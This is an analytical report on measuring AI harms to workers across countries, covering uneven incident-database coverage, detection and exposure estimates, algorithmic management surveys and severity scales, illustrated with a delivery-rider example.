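AI incident databases cover countries very unevenly. Iradukunda (2026) reports in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* that African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3 per cent of incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2 per cent of those in the AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has close to a fifth of the world's population. Most of the African incidents were deepfakes, scams, fraud and similar harms, which Iradukunda thinks are easier to discover than diffuse harms or harms inside institutions. The AIID's editors search African news and fact-checking sites, which may help explain why the AIID's African share is about three times the OECD's.

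AIAAIC's entries are also concentrated in a few countries. In Agarwal and Nene's May 2024 data, the United States had 46.9 per cent of entries, the United Kingdom 6.5 per cent and China 5.9 per cent. India, with about twenty times as many people as the United Kingdom, had 2.3 per cent.

Language accounts for part of the unevenness. McGregor and Varela (2022) state in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* that every report in the AIID was in English until August 2022. They announced that the database would accept reports in 133 languages and translate them by machine. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that reports on the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 still came almost exclusively from English-language media. They warn against treating the database as a map of the underlying harms.

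Even among English-language outlets, journalists in different countries write about different risks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to find and classify the negative effects of AI described in 12,385 articles from six countries. The category that includes inequality and economic harm appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles, 37.3 per cent of the American, 36.8 per cent of the British, 34.5 per cent of the Australian, 28.9 per cent of the Indian and 25.1 per cent of the Israeli. Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (χ² = 54.76 with 5 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001).

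An economic harm in Johannesburg may therefore be more likely to reach a database than one in Delhi. But South African journalists might write more about economic harm simply because more of it happens there, so the shares don't prove this. The sample is also thin, because the researchers could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the approach to 27 countries but again covers only articles in English, so it would miss much of what workers in B read and hear.

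Incidents that involve workers are also hard to find within a database. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the AIID as it stood in August 2024. The database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results, and judged that 57 of the 721 incidents concerned labour. All six results for "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 for "compensation" did.

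The OECD's monitor labels workers as an affected group, and Ledford found 600 such incidents in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024. But the label covers both people whose work AI replaces and people who build AI. The monitor marked 35 per cent of the 600 as future threats, compared with 25 per cent of all its incidents. Many concerned the arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. Ledford concluded that neither database was detailed or reliable enough to guide policy on protecting workers. This conclusion was mostly about American cases, which the databases cover best.

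### From harms to records

Let *E* be the number of workers exposed to a kind of AI system in a year, *H* the number of harms they suffer, and *R* the number of harms that end up in a database. The harm rate is *H*/*E* and the detection rate is *R*/*H*. Since *R* = *E* × (*H*/*E*) × (*R*/*H*),

records = exposure × harm rate × detection rate.

The formula is true by definition if each record represents one harm and assessors have removed duplicates and false reports. Suppose that 10 million workers are exposed in each country and that the detection rates are those in the funnel.

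| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harms per 100,000 exposed workers | 2 | 6 |
| Total harms | 200 | 600 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 2% |
| Records | 60 | 12 |

Country A has five times as many recorded incidents as country B, so AI appears five times as harmful there, although workers in B are three times as likely to be harmed. Dividing the incidents by the number of exposed workers wouldn't correct this, because that number is the same in both countries.

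An assessor can correct the ranking without knowing B's detection rate exactly. Twelve records at a detection rate of 6 per cent would mean 200 harms, the same as in A, so B has more harm than A if its detection rate is below 6 per cent. If local researchers could show that the detection rate was between 1 and 4 per cent, B's harm rate would be between 3 and 12 per 100,000, which is above A's rate of 2 across the whole range.

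Under the formula, Africa's 1.3 per cent share of records could reflect low detection or a small number of exposed workers. If the harm rate were the same as elsewhere, detection in Africa would be about a quarter as good if the continent had 5 per cent of the world's exposed workers, and just as good if it had only 1.3 per cent. Low detection is the more plausible explanation, given how the databases find cases, but measuring the gap requires an estimate of exposure.

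### Comparing a country with its own past

Mengesha and colleagues try to work around missing data by estimating trends instead of levels. An analyst starts with a monitoring question in four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For the rider, the question could be "Among delivery riders in B whose accounts software can close, how many lose an account without a human review per calendar year?" The analyst therefore defines the exposed group and the harm before looking at the numbers.

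The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence in four tiers:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a platform's complete log of closures.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources, for example a survey of riders and a count of app downloads.
- Tier 3 is a range from experts.
- Tier 4 is abstention, which applies when experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

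The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases usually give only a minimum, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number recorded. The two trends together determine which of four trajectories applies.

| Trajectory | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Investigate urgently, perhaps regulate |
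| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Keep monitoring closely |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protect the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue current measures |

If the analyst can't determine one of the trends, the question is unclassifiable.

In their main case study, Mengesha and colleagues examine how often AI chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users in the United States sought support. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to the estimated number of weekly American users of all chatbots, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million by December 2025. This gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12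 million in 2025.

The harm estimates were based on OpenAI's evaluations of how its models responded. The estimated share of undesired responses was about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. Harmful conversations therefore rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but harm per exposure fell from 0.60 to 0.33, and the trend was classified as "mitigating". Allowing for uncertainty of a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, the probability of "mitigating" was 58.6 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating".

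Total harm grew, but much more slowly than the number of records. Fully matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor, while the estimated risk per conversation nearly halved. Many of the matching entries were general articles or repeats. After Mengesha and colleagues removed these from the OECD's results, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

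The result depends heavily on one company, OpenAI. The number of conversations appears in both estimates and cancels out, so harm per exposure in this calculation is the average share of undesired responses. If OpenAI's evaluations were too generous to its newer models, or if other companies' chatbots improved less, the fall in harm per exposure could be smaller or absent. An assessor of riders' accounts who relied on a platform's own log would face the same problem.

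### When detection improves

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than single estimates because stable biases cancel out, assuming a fixed measurement protocol. The formula shows why. Between year 1 and year 2,

*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*E*₂ / *E*₁) × (harm rate₂ / harm rate₁) × (detection rate₂ / detection rate₁).

If detection stays at 2 per cent, the last ratio is 1, and the records grow as fast as the harms. B's detection rate can differ from A's, as long as it also stays constant. An assessor could therefore compare the trends in A and B even though the levels aren't comparable, much as a constant bias in survey answers cancels out in comparisons within a country.

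Suppose instead that a riders' association in B opens a hotline, and the share of harms recorded rises from 2 to 4 per cent. The number of exposed workers grows from 10 million to 12 million, and the harm rate falls from 6 to 5 per 100,000. B has 600 harms in both years, but its records double from 12 to 24.

| Country B | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers | 10 million | 12 million | +20% |
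| True harms per million workers | 60 | 50 | −17% |
| Records per million workers | 1.2 | 2.0 | +67% |

The correct label for B is "mitigating", but an analyst who used records to measure harm would choose "escalating". That would penalise B for collecting reports from its riders, and a government could improve its rated trajectory by closing the hotline.

A fixed protocol doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the analyst's method the same. Riders can still become readier to complain, and journalists more interested. The uncertainty calculation doesn't solve the problem either, because it spreads each estimate around its central value. Allowing for more error widens that spread but doesn't move a wrong central value closer to the right one. Mengesha and colleagues reduce the danger by using incident databases only as a minimum where better sources exist, but such sources will often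 be missing for informal workers.

Detection of AI incidents has not been stable so far. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 108 incidents added to the AIID between November 2025 and January 2026, and for May to July 2026 Atherton counted 148. The later count includes a cluster from Kosovo that came from the editors' own effort to collect cases there, so the cluster is not a sign of growing harm in Kosovo. The OECD's monitor switched from older machine learning to language models in November 2024. The OECD is re-labelling the earlier entries to make them consistent, but this can't recover incidents that no news story covered. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also shows that the share of coverage each of 14 themes receives shifts over time.

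### What injury statistics can teach

Labour statisticians have dealt with the same problem for much longer, because countries that record workplace injuries well appear more dangerous than those that don't. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts accidents that keep a worker off the job for more than three days. In recent years France and Spain have reported more than 2,000 non-fatal accidents a year per 100,000 workers, while Romania and Bulgaria have reported fewer than 100. Yet Romania and Bulgaria have had fatal accident rates above the EU average. Work there is unlikely to be deadlier than average but otherwise more than twenty times safer than in France and Spain, so many non-fatal accidents probably go unrecorded.

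Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, so statisticians use the ratio of fatal to non-fatal accidents to check for under-reporting. The EU had about 900 non-fatal accidents for each fatal one in 2022. Suppose a country reports 3 deaths and 90 non-fatal accidents per 100,000 workers. At the EU ratio it should have about 2,700 non-fatal accidents, so its records would contain roughly 3 per cent of them. This correction is rough, because logging and mining have more deaths per injury than office work, and a country with many loggers should have fewer non-fatal accidents per death. Deaths of informal workers can also go unrecorded, in which case even the corrected figure is too low.

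AI harms to workers have no obvious equivalent of a death, which tends to be recorded even when other harms are not. For riders, the closest equivalent may be a permanent account closure, if the platform's log or payment records show when a rider's income stopped. An assessor could then compare closures with complaints in each country. A country with many closures and hardly any complaints probably detects harms poorly.

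Capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals, is another correction. Researchers take two lists of cases and count how many appear on both. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. Suppose a hotline in B recorded 200 closed accounts, a survey by a local charity found 150, and 30 were on both lists. The survey found 30 of the hotline's 200 cases, or 15 per cent. If it also found 15 per cent of all cases, there were 150 / 0.15 = 1,000 in total.

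The method assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. If riders who call the hotline are also easier for the charity to find, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. An overlap of 60, for example, would give an estimate of 500. The estimate also leaves out riders who had no chance of being on either list. The OECD's monitor and the AIID are unsuitable as the two lists because both depend largely on the same kind of news coverage.

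Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues applied the method to workplace injuries and illnesses in Michigan between 1999 and 2001. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (2006), they matched cases in the federal government's survey with cases in other records, such as workers' compensation claims. The federal system missed 61 per cent of the cases, and up to 68 per cent once they used capture–recapture to estimate the cases missing from every source. So even in a rich country that requires employers to record injuries, the official figures included perhaps a third of cases. The 30 per cent detection rate for A in the worked example may be too high for AI harms, which are usually harder to recognise than a broken arm.

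### What companies have to report

Mandatory reporting could uncover more incidents without relying on journalists, but current laws cover few of the harms that matter most to workers. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to national authorities. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this requirement to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for those that manage workers. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

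High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include software that recruits, monitors or dismisses workers or allocates their tasks, so the Act should cover a platform that uses software to close riders' accounts in the EU. But the Act limits serious incidents to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A job loss, a pay cut or a month without work would count only if it involved such a breach. Mengesha and colleagues also note that the Act doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the incident reports.

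The American state laws are narrower still. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply only to a handful of developers of frontier (the most capable) models. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and Mengesha and colleagues report that neither requires public disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, gives reporting deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and describes a similar Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. None of these laws apply to a delivery platform that doesn't develop frontier models, even if its software closes many accounts. They also leave out most of the injuries, discrimination and overwork that AI might cause in a workplace.

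If regulators widened these laws to cover ordinary harms to workers and published the reports, the comparison between countries could become less accurate before it improved. Suppose A adopted such a law and its detection rate doubled to 60 per cent, while B's stayed at 2 per cent. A would then have 120 records to B's 12 and look ten times worse, although B's workers would still suffer three times as much harm.

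## How many workers in each country are exposed to AI?

Even if every country recorded harms equally well, an assessor would still need to know how many workers in each country were at risk. This number is exposure in the records formula. Economists have published many estimates of exposure to AI, but most measure how much of people's work AI could do, which has little to do with whether software can close a rider's account.

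### From tasks to a national score

An exposure index starts with a list of the tasks in each occupation. Workers, experts or a language model score each task for how much of it AI could do. The average of an occupation's task scores is the occupation's score. The national score is the average across occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. If *c*ⱼ is the number of people in occupation *j* and *e*ⱼ is that occupation's score, then

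national exposure = Σ *c*ⱼ*e*ⱼ / Σ *c*ⱼ.

Suppose every worker in countries A and B is either a clerk, with an AI exposure score of 0.6, or a farmer, with a score of 0.1. If 80 per cent of workers in A are clerks, A's average score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. If 20 per cent of workers in B are clerks, B's average score is 0.20.

Most indices change only the employment figures between countries, so clerks in B get the same score as clerks in the country that supplied the task list. But clerks in B may keep records on paper and spend most of the day serving people at a counter. If their true score is 0.3, B should score 0.14, and the index overstates B's exposure by more than 40 per cent. Of twelve such indices reviewed by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, most used fixed job descriptions from O\*NET, an American government database of occupations (cited in Gmyrek,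 Viollaz and Winkler, 2026, *Disruption without Dividend?*).

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, applied one set of AI exposure scores for occupations to 141 countries. Luxembourg had the highest national score, 0.37, and Burundi the lowest, 0.14. The researchers acknowledge that a software engineer in New Delhi gets the same score as one in San Francisco. Their occupational categories are also broad, grouping lawyers with musicians, and they had no suitable employment data for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia. The share of workers in white-collar jobs alone explained 91 per cent of the variation in national scores, so the index is close to a measure of that share.

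### Polish tasks, global scores

Murugan and colleagues took their occupational scores from an index of exposure to generative AI that the ILO built with NASK, a Polish state research institute. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) drew a representative sample of 2,861 tasks from the 29,753 in Poland's official classification of occupations. They then surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland, who each rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group on a scale from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential).

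Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and for 91.5 per cent of the tasks nobody reported doing something similar at work. Experts therefore reviewed 608 of the tasks. For example, they cut the score for a welding task from the workers' 0.43 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two language models weighed the workers' and experts' scores against each other and predicted adjustments for the other sampled tasks. Finally, a language model used the results as examples to score all the tasks in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, so the final scores are extrapolated from Polish ratings.

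An occupation counts as exposed if the average of its task scores plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, is at least 0.5. By this definition, about a quarter of the world's workers are in exposed occupations, with 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. The most exposed group, which consists mostly of clerical jobs, accounts for 3.3 per cent of the world's workers.

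Gmyrek and colleagues accept that tasks can vary significantly between countries, especially developing ones, but defend a global index. They scored what the technology could do rather than what is likely to happen in a particular country, and they combined the views of Polish and international experts. They argue that Poland is a better starting point than the United States because its income is between those of the richest and the emerging economies. Using ISCO-08 also lets them link the scores to national labour surveys without first matching foreign jobs to American ones. When they scored the Polish task list and the much shorter international one separately, the average scores for occupations had a correlation of 0.92.

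Whether a language model can draft a letter hardly depends on the country, so the argument about technology is sound for a single task. But the number of letters a secretary drafts does depend on the country, as does whether the office has a computer. The correlation of 0.92 doesn't settle whether these differences matter, because the same model scored both lists from the same examples, and neither list describes what secretaries do in Burundi.

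The index is a poor guide to the risks that delivery riders face. Motorcycle drivers have a mean score of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.17, which add up to 0.42, so they don't count as exposed. Car, taxi and van drivers do, with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.23, as do messengers and package deliverers, with 0.37 and 0.19. A courier could therefore be counted as exposed after changing vehicles, or because a statistical office gave the job a different code, although the same software could close the courier's account in every case.

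Gmyrek later concluded, with Viollaz and Winkler, that fixed occupational scores systematically overestimate the impact of generative AI in developing countries. Skills surveys showed that workers there do far fewer analytical tasks than workers in rich countries, even in occupations that the index rates as highly exposed. The estimates also depend on the employment data. Using the same ILO–NASK scores with detailed surveys from 50 countries, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that about 32 per cent of workers in high-income countries and 15 per cent in low-income countries were exposed. The earlier estimate for low-income countries was 11 per cent.

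### Asking workers what they do

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, replaced the single task list with surveys in which workers describe their own jobs. They started from an existing American index that links advances in AI, such as translation and image recognition, to the human abilities each occupation requires. They used an OECD survey of American adults to estimate which answers go with which abilities. The survey asks, for example, how often people use email, read professional journals, give presentations or do physical work for long periods. The new scores correlated at 0.91 with the original index across American occupations.

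The researchers applied the same links to survey answers from 53 countries, and predicted scores for another 55 from data such as income, internet use and schooling. Average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 US standard deviations below the US average when they applied the American index everywhere, and 0.8 below when they used workers' own answers. High-income countries had 25.9 per cent of the workers in the analysis but 59.1 per cent of the most exposed quarter.

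Differences in tasks within occupations explained about 78 per cent of the variation between countries, and the mix of occupations explained the other 22 per cent. That 22 per cent combines 31 per cent for the mix itself and minus 9 per cent for its interaction with tasks. The interaction is negative because the occupations whose tasks differ most from American ones, such as managers and professionals, also employ fewer people in poorer countries. In the example of A and B, clerks' lower true score in B likewise matters less because B has few clerks.

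Lewandowski and colleagues left farmers out of these percentages for every country because the surveys in 12 low- and middle-income countries covered only cities. According to Murugan and colleagues, farmers make up 73 per cent of workers in Mozambique and 0.4 per cent in the United States. If Lewandowski and colleagues had included farmers, the mix of occupations would probably have explained more of the gap. They also made no estimates for countries poorer than Kenya, and they collected much of the data before ChatGPT existed.

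Lewandowski and colleagues also estimated the links between survey answers and abilities from American workers, and their method assumes that those links hold elsewhere, which is close to requiring metric invariance. But an American who emails at work every day may be writing reports, while a shop assistant in Nairobi who gives the same answer may be forwarding orders from a phone. Still, survey answers from 53 countries are better evidence about tasks than one country's job descriptions, and they support the conclusion that fixed scores exaggerate exposure in poorer countries.

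### Asking a language model about each country

Workers' answers show which tasks people do, but the same task can also be easier to automate in one country than in another. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a Google language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge whether 18,797 American tasks would be exposed to automation under the conditions of each of 124 countries. A task counts as exposed if current technology, including robots and ordinary software as well as AI, could take over a significant share of its core at acceptable quality and cost. AI was central to about 35 per cent of exposed tasks at the low-income end of the range and more than 70 per cent at the high-income end.

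The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income economies, 43.2 per cent of task–country pairs (one task judged for one country) counted as exposed by the US benchmark but not by the local one, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income economies. Checking land titles, for example, is easier to automate where an official registry holds the records than where the work depends on knowing the local office and its brokers. The median correlation between a country's ranking of occupations and the American ranking was also lower in low-income countries (0.76) than in high-income ones (0.95).

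Garg and colleagues tested the labels against data on the technology that firms use. They fitted a statistical model to all countries but one, predicted the results for the one left out, and repeated this for each country. In a World Bank survey of firms, the local labels predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries. In Eurostat data, adding the local AI scores to fixed scores and measures of readiness improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries.

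Garg and colleagues also looked at whether technology would replace workers or assist them. Countries with more informal employment had fewer exposed tasks, but technology was more likely to replace workers outright in those tasks. Among countries at similar income levels, the second pattern reversed, and those with more informal employment had a smaller share of outright replacement. Poor countries tend to have both more informal work and more of the simple, rule-based automation that replaces people, so the original pattern probably reflected poverty more than informality. The researchers hypothesize that formal employment raises labour costs and so gives firms more reason to replace workers. Their data can't establish the cause, and the findings concern what automation could do in each country, not jobs that workers have lost.

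The main weakness is that a language model produced the labels. When Garg and colleagues had a second model classify 18,169 cases, 95 per cent of its answers were within one level of the first model's, but the scale has only four levels. The two models agreed on whether a task was exposed at all in 75.1 per cent of cases, while random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time. Garg and colleagues also point out that models can agree because they make the same errors.

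A language model's scores may also reflect stereotypes about a country. The model could give nearly every task in South Sudan a low exposure score because its training data associate the country with poverty, and the scores would look well informed. Country and occupation averages explained all but 7.3 per cent of the variation in exposure. Real differences in infrastructure, which affect most jobs at once, could produce this pattern, but so could a general prejudice about a country. Changing the country's name and comparing the scores doesn't separate the two, because the scores are supposed to differ between countries.

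Tests against real firms are therefore more convincing than agreement between models. But 23 of the test countries come from a European dataset and only 12 from the World Bank's, and both tests concern firms' technology. The tests give an assessor good reason to prefer local labels to fixed scores in general, but much less reason to trust the exact figure for South Sudan.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates how many people actually use AI, which measures of what AI could do don't show. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The rate was 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 per cent in the United States. *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that use in the second half of 2025 was 24.7 per cent in the Global North and 14.1 per cent in the Global South.

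The estimates are weakest for the countries where an assessor most needs them. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft scales up anonymised data from its own platforms to represent each country's population. Countries with too little data get the average for their region, so several in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. If B is one of them, its figure doesn't show how B differs from its neighbours.

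The numbers also cover people who open certain AI websites and apps. Our World in Data notes that they exclude AI features inside other software, such as the systems that companies run. A delivery rider who never opens a chatbot doesn't count as a user, even if AI assigns every delivery.

Technical exposure predicts AI use across countries. In the analysis by Murugan and colleagues, national exposure scores explained 77 per cent of the variation in the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and 61 per cent of the variation in Microsoft's estimates of AI use. But the scores added almost nothing once the analysis included income per person and the white-collar share of the workforce, so those two statistics alone could predict a country's chatbot use about as well.

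### Who works under algorithmic management

For the rider, the relevant exposure is to software that manages people. The best comparable data come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The share of managers whose firms had adopted at least one of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers was 90 per cent in the United States, 81 per cent in France, 78 per cent in Germany and in Spain, 76 per cent in Italy and 40 per cent in Japan.

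| | Any tool | Tools to instruct | Tools to monitor | Tools to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Four European countries, average | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The figure for "any tool" leaves out most of the differences between countries. By that measure, the United States is only 11 percentage points above the European average. But the OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76 per cent of American managers said their firms had ten or more tools, while European firms most often had three to five, and 29 per cent of Japanese firms had just one. The gap is wider still for the more intrusive tools. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, says that 55 per cent of American firms monitored workers' conversations and communications,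 compared with 6 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in Japan.

The OECD attributes its high figures partly to its broad definition. The 15 tools include software that records working time or draws up schedules, and they need not use AI. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that a quarter of European workplaces use algorithms or AI to make decisions that affect employees' working lives, and also cites the OECD's figure of eight in ten companies. An assessor could use either figure for European workers' exposure to algorithmic management, and the choice would change the harm rate by a factor of about three.

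Managers' answers may also mean different things in different countries. American managers reported almost equally high use of all three kinds of tool, whereas European managers reported far fewer tools for evaluation than for instruction. American firms may really use all three kinds widely, or American managers may be more willing to say yes. Anchoring vignettes that describe a particular piece of software could help distinguish these explanations.

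The survey by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) covered six countries, all rich, and sampled only firms with 20 or more employees. It measured the share of firms that have a tool, not the number of workers the tool manages. A large warehouse and a small office that use scheduling software each count as an adopter. Riders who work as contractors may not appear in any firm's headcount.

The choice of exposure measure can change which country looks worse. Suppose that countries A and B each have 100 million workers, and that software wrongly closes 400 riders' accounts in A and 200 in B. Platforms manage 1 million riders in A and 2 million in B, and 34 per cent of workers in A and 11 per cent in B are in exposed occupations, which are ILO figures. A has more wrongful closures per million platform riders (400 against 100), but B has more per million workers in exposed occupations (about 18 against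 12).

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly closed accounts | 400 | 200 |
| Per 100,000 workers in exposed occupations | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Per 100,000 riders that platforms manage | 40 | 10 |

Riders in country A are four times as likely to lose an account as riders in country B, although B has the higher rate if the assessor divides by workers in exposed occupations. The rate per rider is the right one for this harm, because only riders on a platform can lose their accounts. To compare job losses among clerks replaced by chatbots, an assessor would need a count of clerks instead.

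### Informal work and harm itself

None of these measures covers informal work well. Garg and colleagues say that the American task list can't capture every difference in what people do, especially in informal or locally organised work. The surveys Lewandowski and colleagues use leave out farmers, and the OECD's survey leaves out small firms. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which summarises research on Latin America, reports that informality greatly reduces measured exposure. Generative AI could affect between 26 and 38 per cent of jobs there, but only 2 to 5 per cent are at serious risk of automation.

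The low measured exposure of informal workers may be partly real. A street vendor does few things that a chatbot could take over. But task scores don't measure the business a vendor loses to a delivery app, because the app doesn't do the vendor's tasks.

Exposure measures don't count harm. Gmyrek and colleagues stress that their figures show exposure, not the actual effect on employment, and are an upper limit on the jobs that generative AI could affect if everyone adopted it fully. Exposure can also be good for workers. Murugan and colleagues cite a study in which generative AI helped call-centre staff solve 15 per cent more customer problems per hour, with larger gains for less experienced staff.

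The balance between gain and loss can differ between countries with equal exposure. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that workers in jobs open to automation usually have internet access, even in low-income countries, so AI could replace them fairly quickly. Workers whom AI could help often lack adequate access. In Latin America, about 17 million people without it hold jobs that AI could make more productive. The same exposure may therefore bring more harm relative to benefit in countries where fewer of these workers have adequate access.

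A job lost in one country may also reduce incomes in another. Remittances, the money that workers abroad send home, made up 47.9 per cent of Tajikistan's GDP in 2024, and most of them come from Russia. Murugan and colleagues gave Tajikistan a direct exposure score of 0.222, which rose to 0.300 when they included the exposure of the countries where the money is earned. If a Tajik worker in Moscow loses a job to AI, a count by place of work would record the harm in Russia, although a family in Tajikistan may lose most of its income.

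## Is the same harm equally severe everywhere?

The number of closed accounts per rider counts every closure equally, although the uninsured rider in country B may suffer more than the insured rider in country A. A severity score is supposed to reflect that difference, but whether it does so fairly depends on what the assessor has in mind when choosing a number.

### The loss, its effects and the wrong

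People use the word "severe" for at least three judgements. One is how much income a worker loses and for how long. Another is what the loss does to the worker, which depends on savings, insurance and other work. A third is how wrong people in the worker's country think it is for software to close an account without explanation.

The earlier example of insurance payments gave every rider the same wage. With wages closer to those in real countries, the three judgements no longer match. Suppose that each rider lives alone and the loss lasts six weeks. In A, insurance replaces 60 per cent of the rider's pay. In B, the rider finds odd jobs. In C, the rider is legally entitled to insurance, but nobody processes the claim. That rider gets a few hours on a rival app. The amounts are invented and given in international dollars, which economists adjust so that a dollar buys about the same everywhere.

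| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily income before the closure | $60 | $6 | $15 |
| Daily income after it | $36 | $2.50 | $6 |
| Loss per day | $24 | $3.50 | $9 |
| Share of income lost | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| Loss over six weeks | $1,008 | $147 | $378 |

A's rider loses nearly seven times as much as B's in dollars, but the least of the three as a share of income. The riders in B and C lose about the same share. Neither row covers the third judgement. Newspapers in A may treat the closure as a scandal, while riders in B may think this is simply how apps work.

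An assessor could score only what the platform did, which was to close an account without a human check or a stated reason. The platform did this in all three countries, so it would get the same score in each. That suits a regulator deciding whether to penalise the platform, but a closure that leaves someone short of food would count the same as one where the worker has insurance to fall back on.

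Scoring only the consequences would give the platform a better score in A than in B for identical conduct, because insurance paid for by other people in A reduces the share of income the rider loses there. The platform's score would improve again if A's government raised the benefit. Consequences also take weeks to appear, and by then the rider may have lost income for other reasons.

It is better to score the platform's conduct and the state's support for workers separately. If an assessor multiplied them into one number, a low score could mean either a careful platform or a generous state, and nobody could tell which.

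### What the severity scales measure

The most detailed severity ratings of AI incidents come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers the cases in the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which had 1,498 incidents. The tracker rates each incident for ten types of harm, none of which is labour: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Only 24 of the incidents fall in its domain of socioeconomic and environmental harms.

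Each type of harm gets three ratings, so each incident has 30. Direct severity covers harm that the incident caused, such as the rider's lost pay. Indirect severity covers secondary harm, such as an eviction after the rider misses the rent. Inferred severity covers unstated harm that the rater deduces from the reports.

The tracker now has 13 types of harm, after the addition of psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the scale rates individual incidents and so misses harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement.

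A rater would probably put a closed account under financial loss. The research group MIT FutureTech has published the thresholds of a closely related scale, which draws on the tracker's scale and on a list of AI harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. The MIT scale's columns for money and privacy work differently.

| Level | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
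| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

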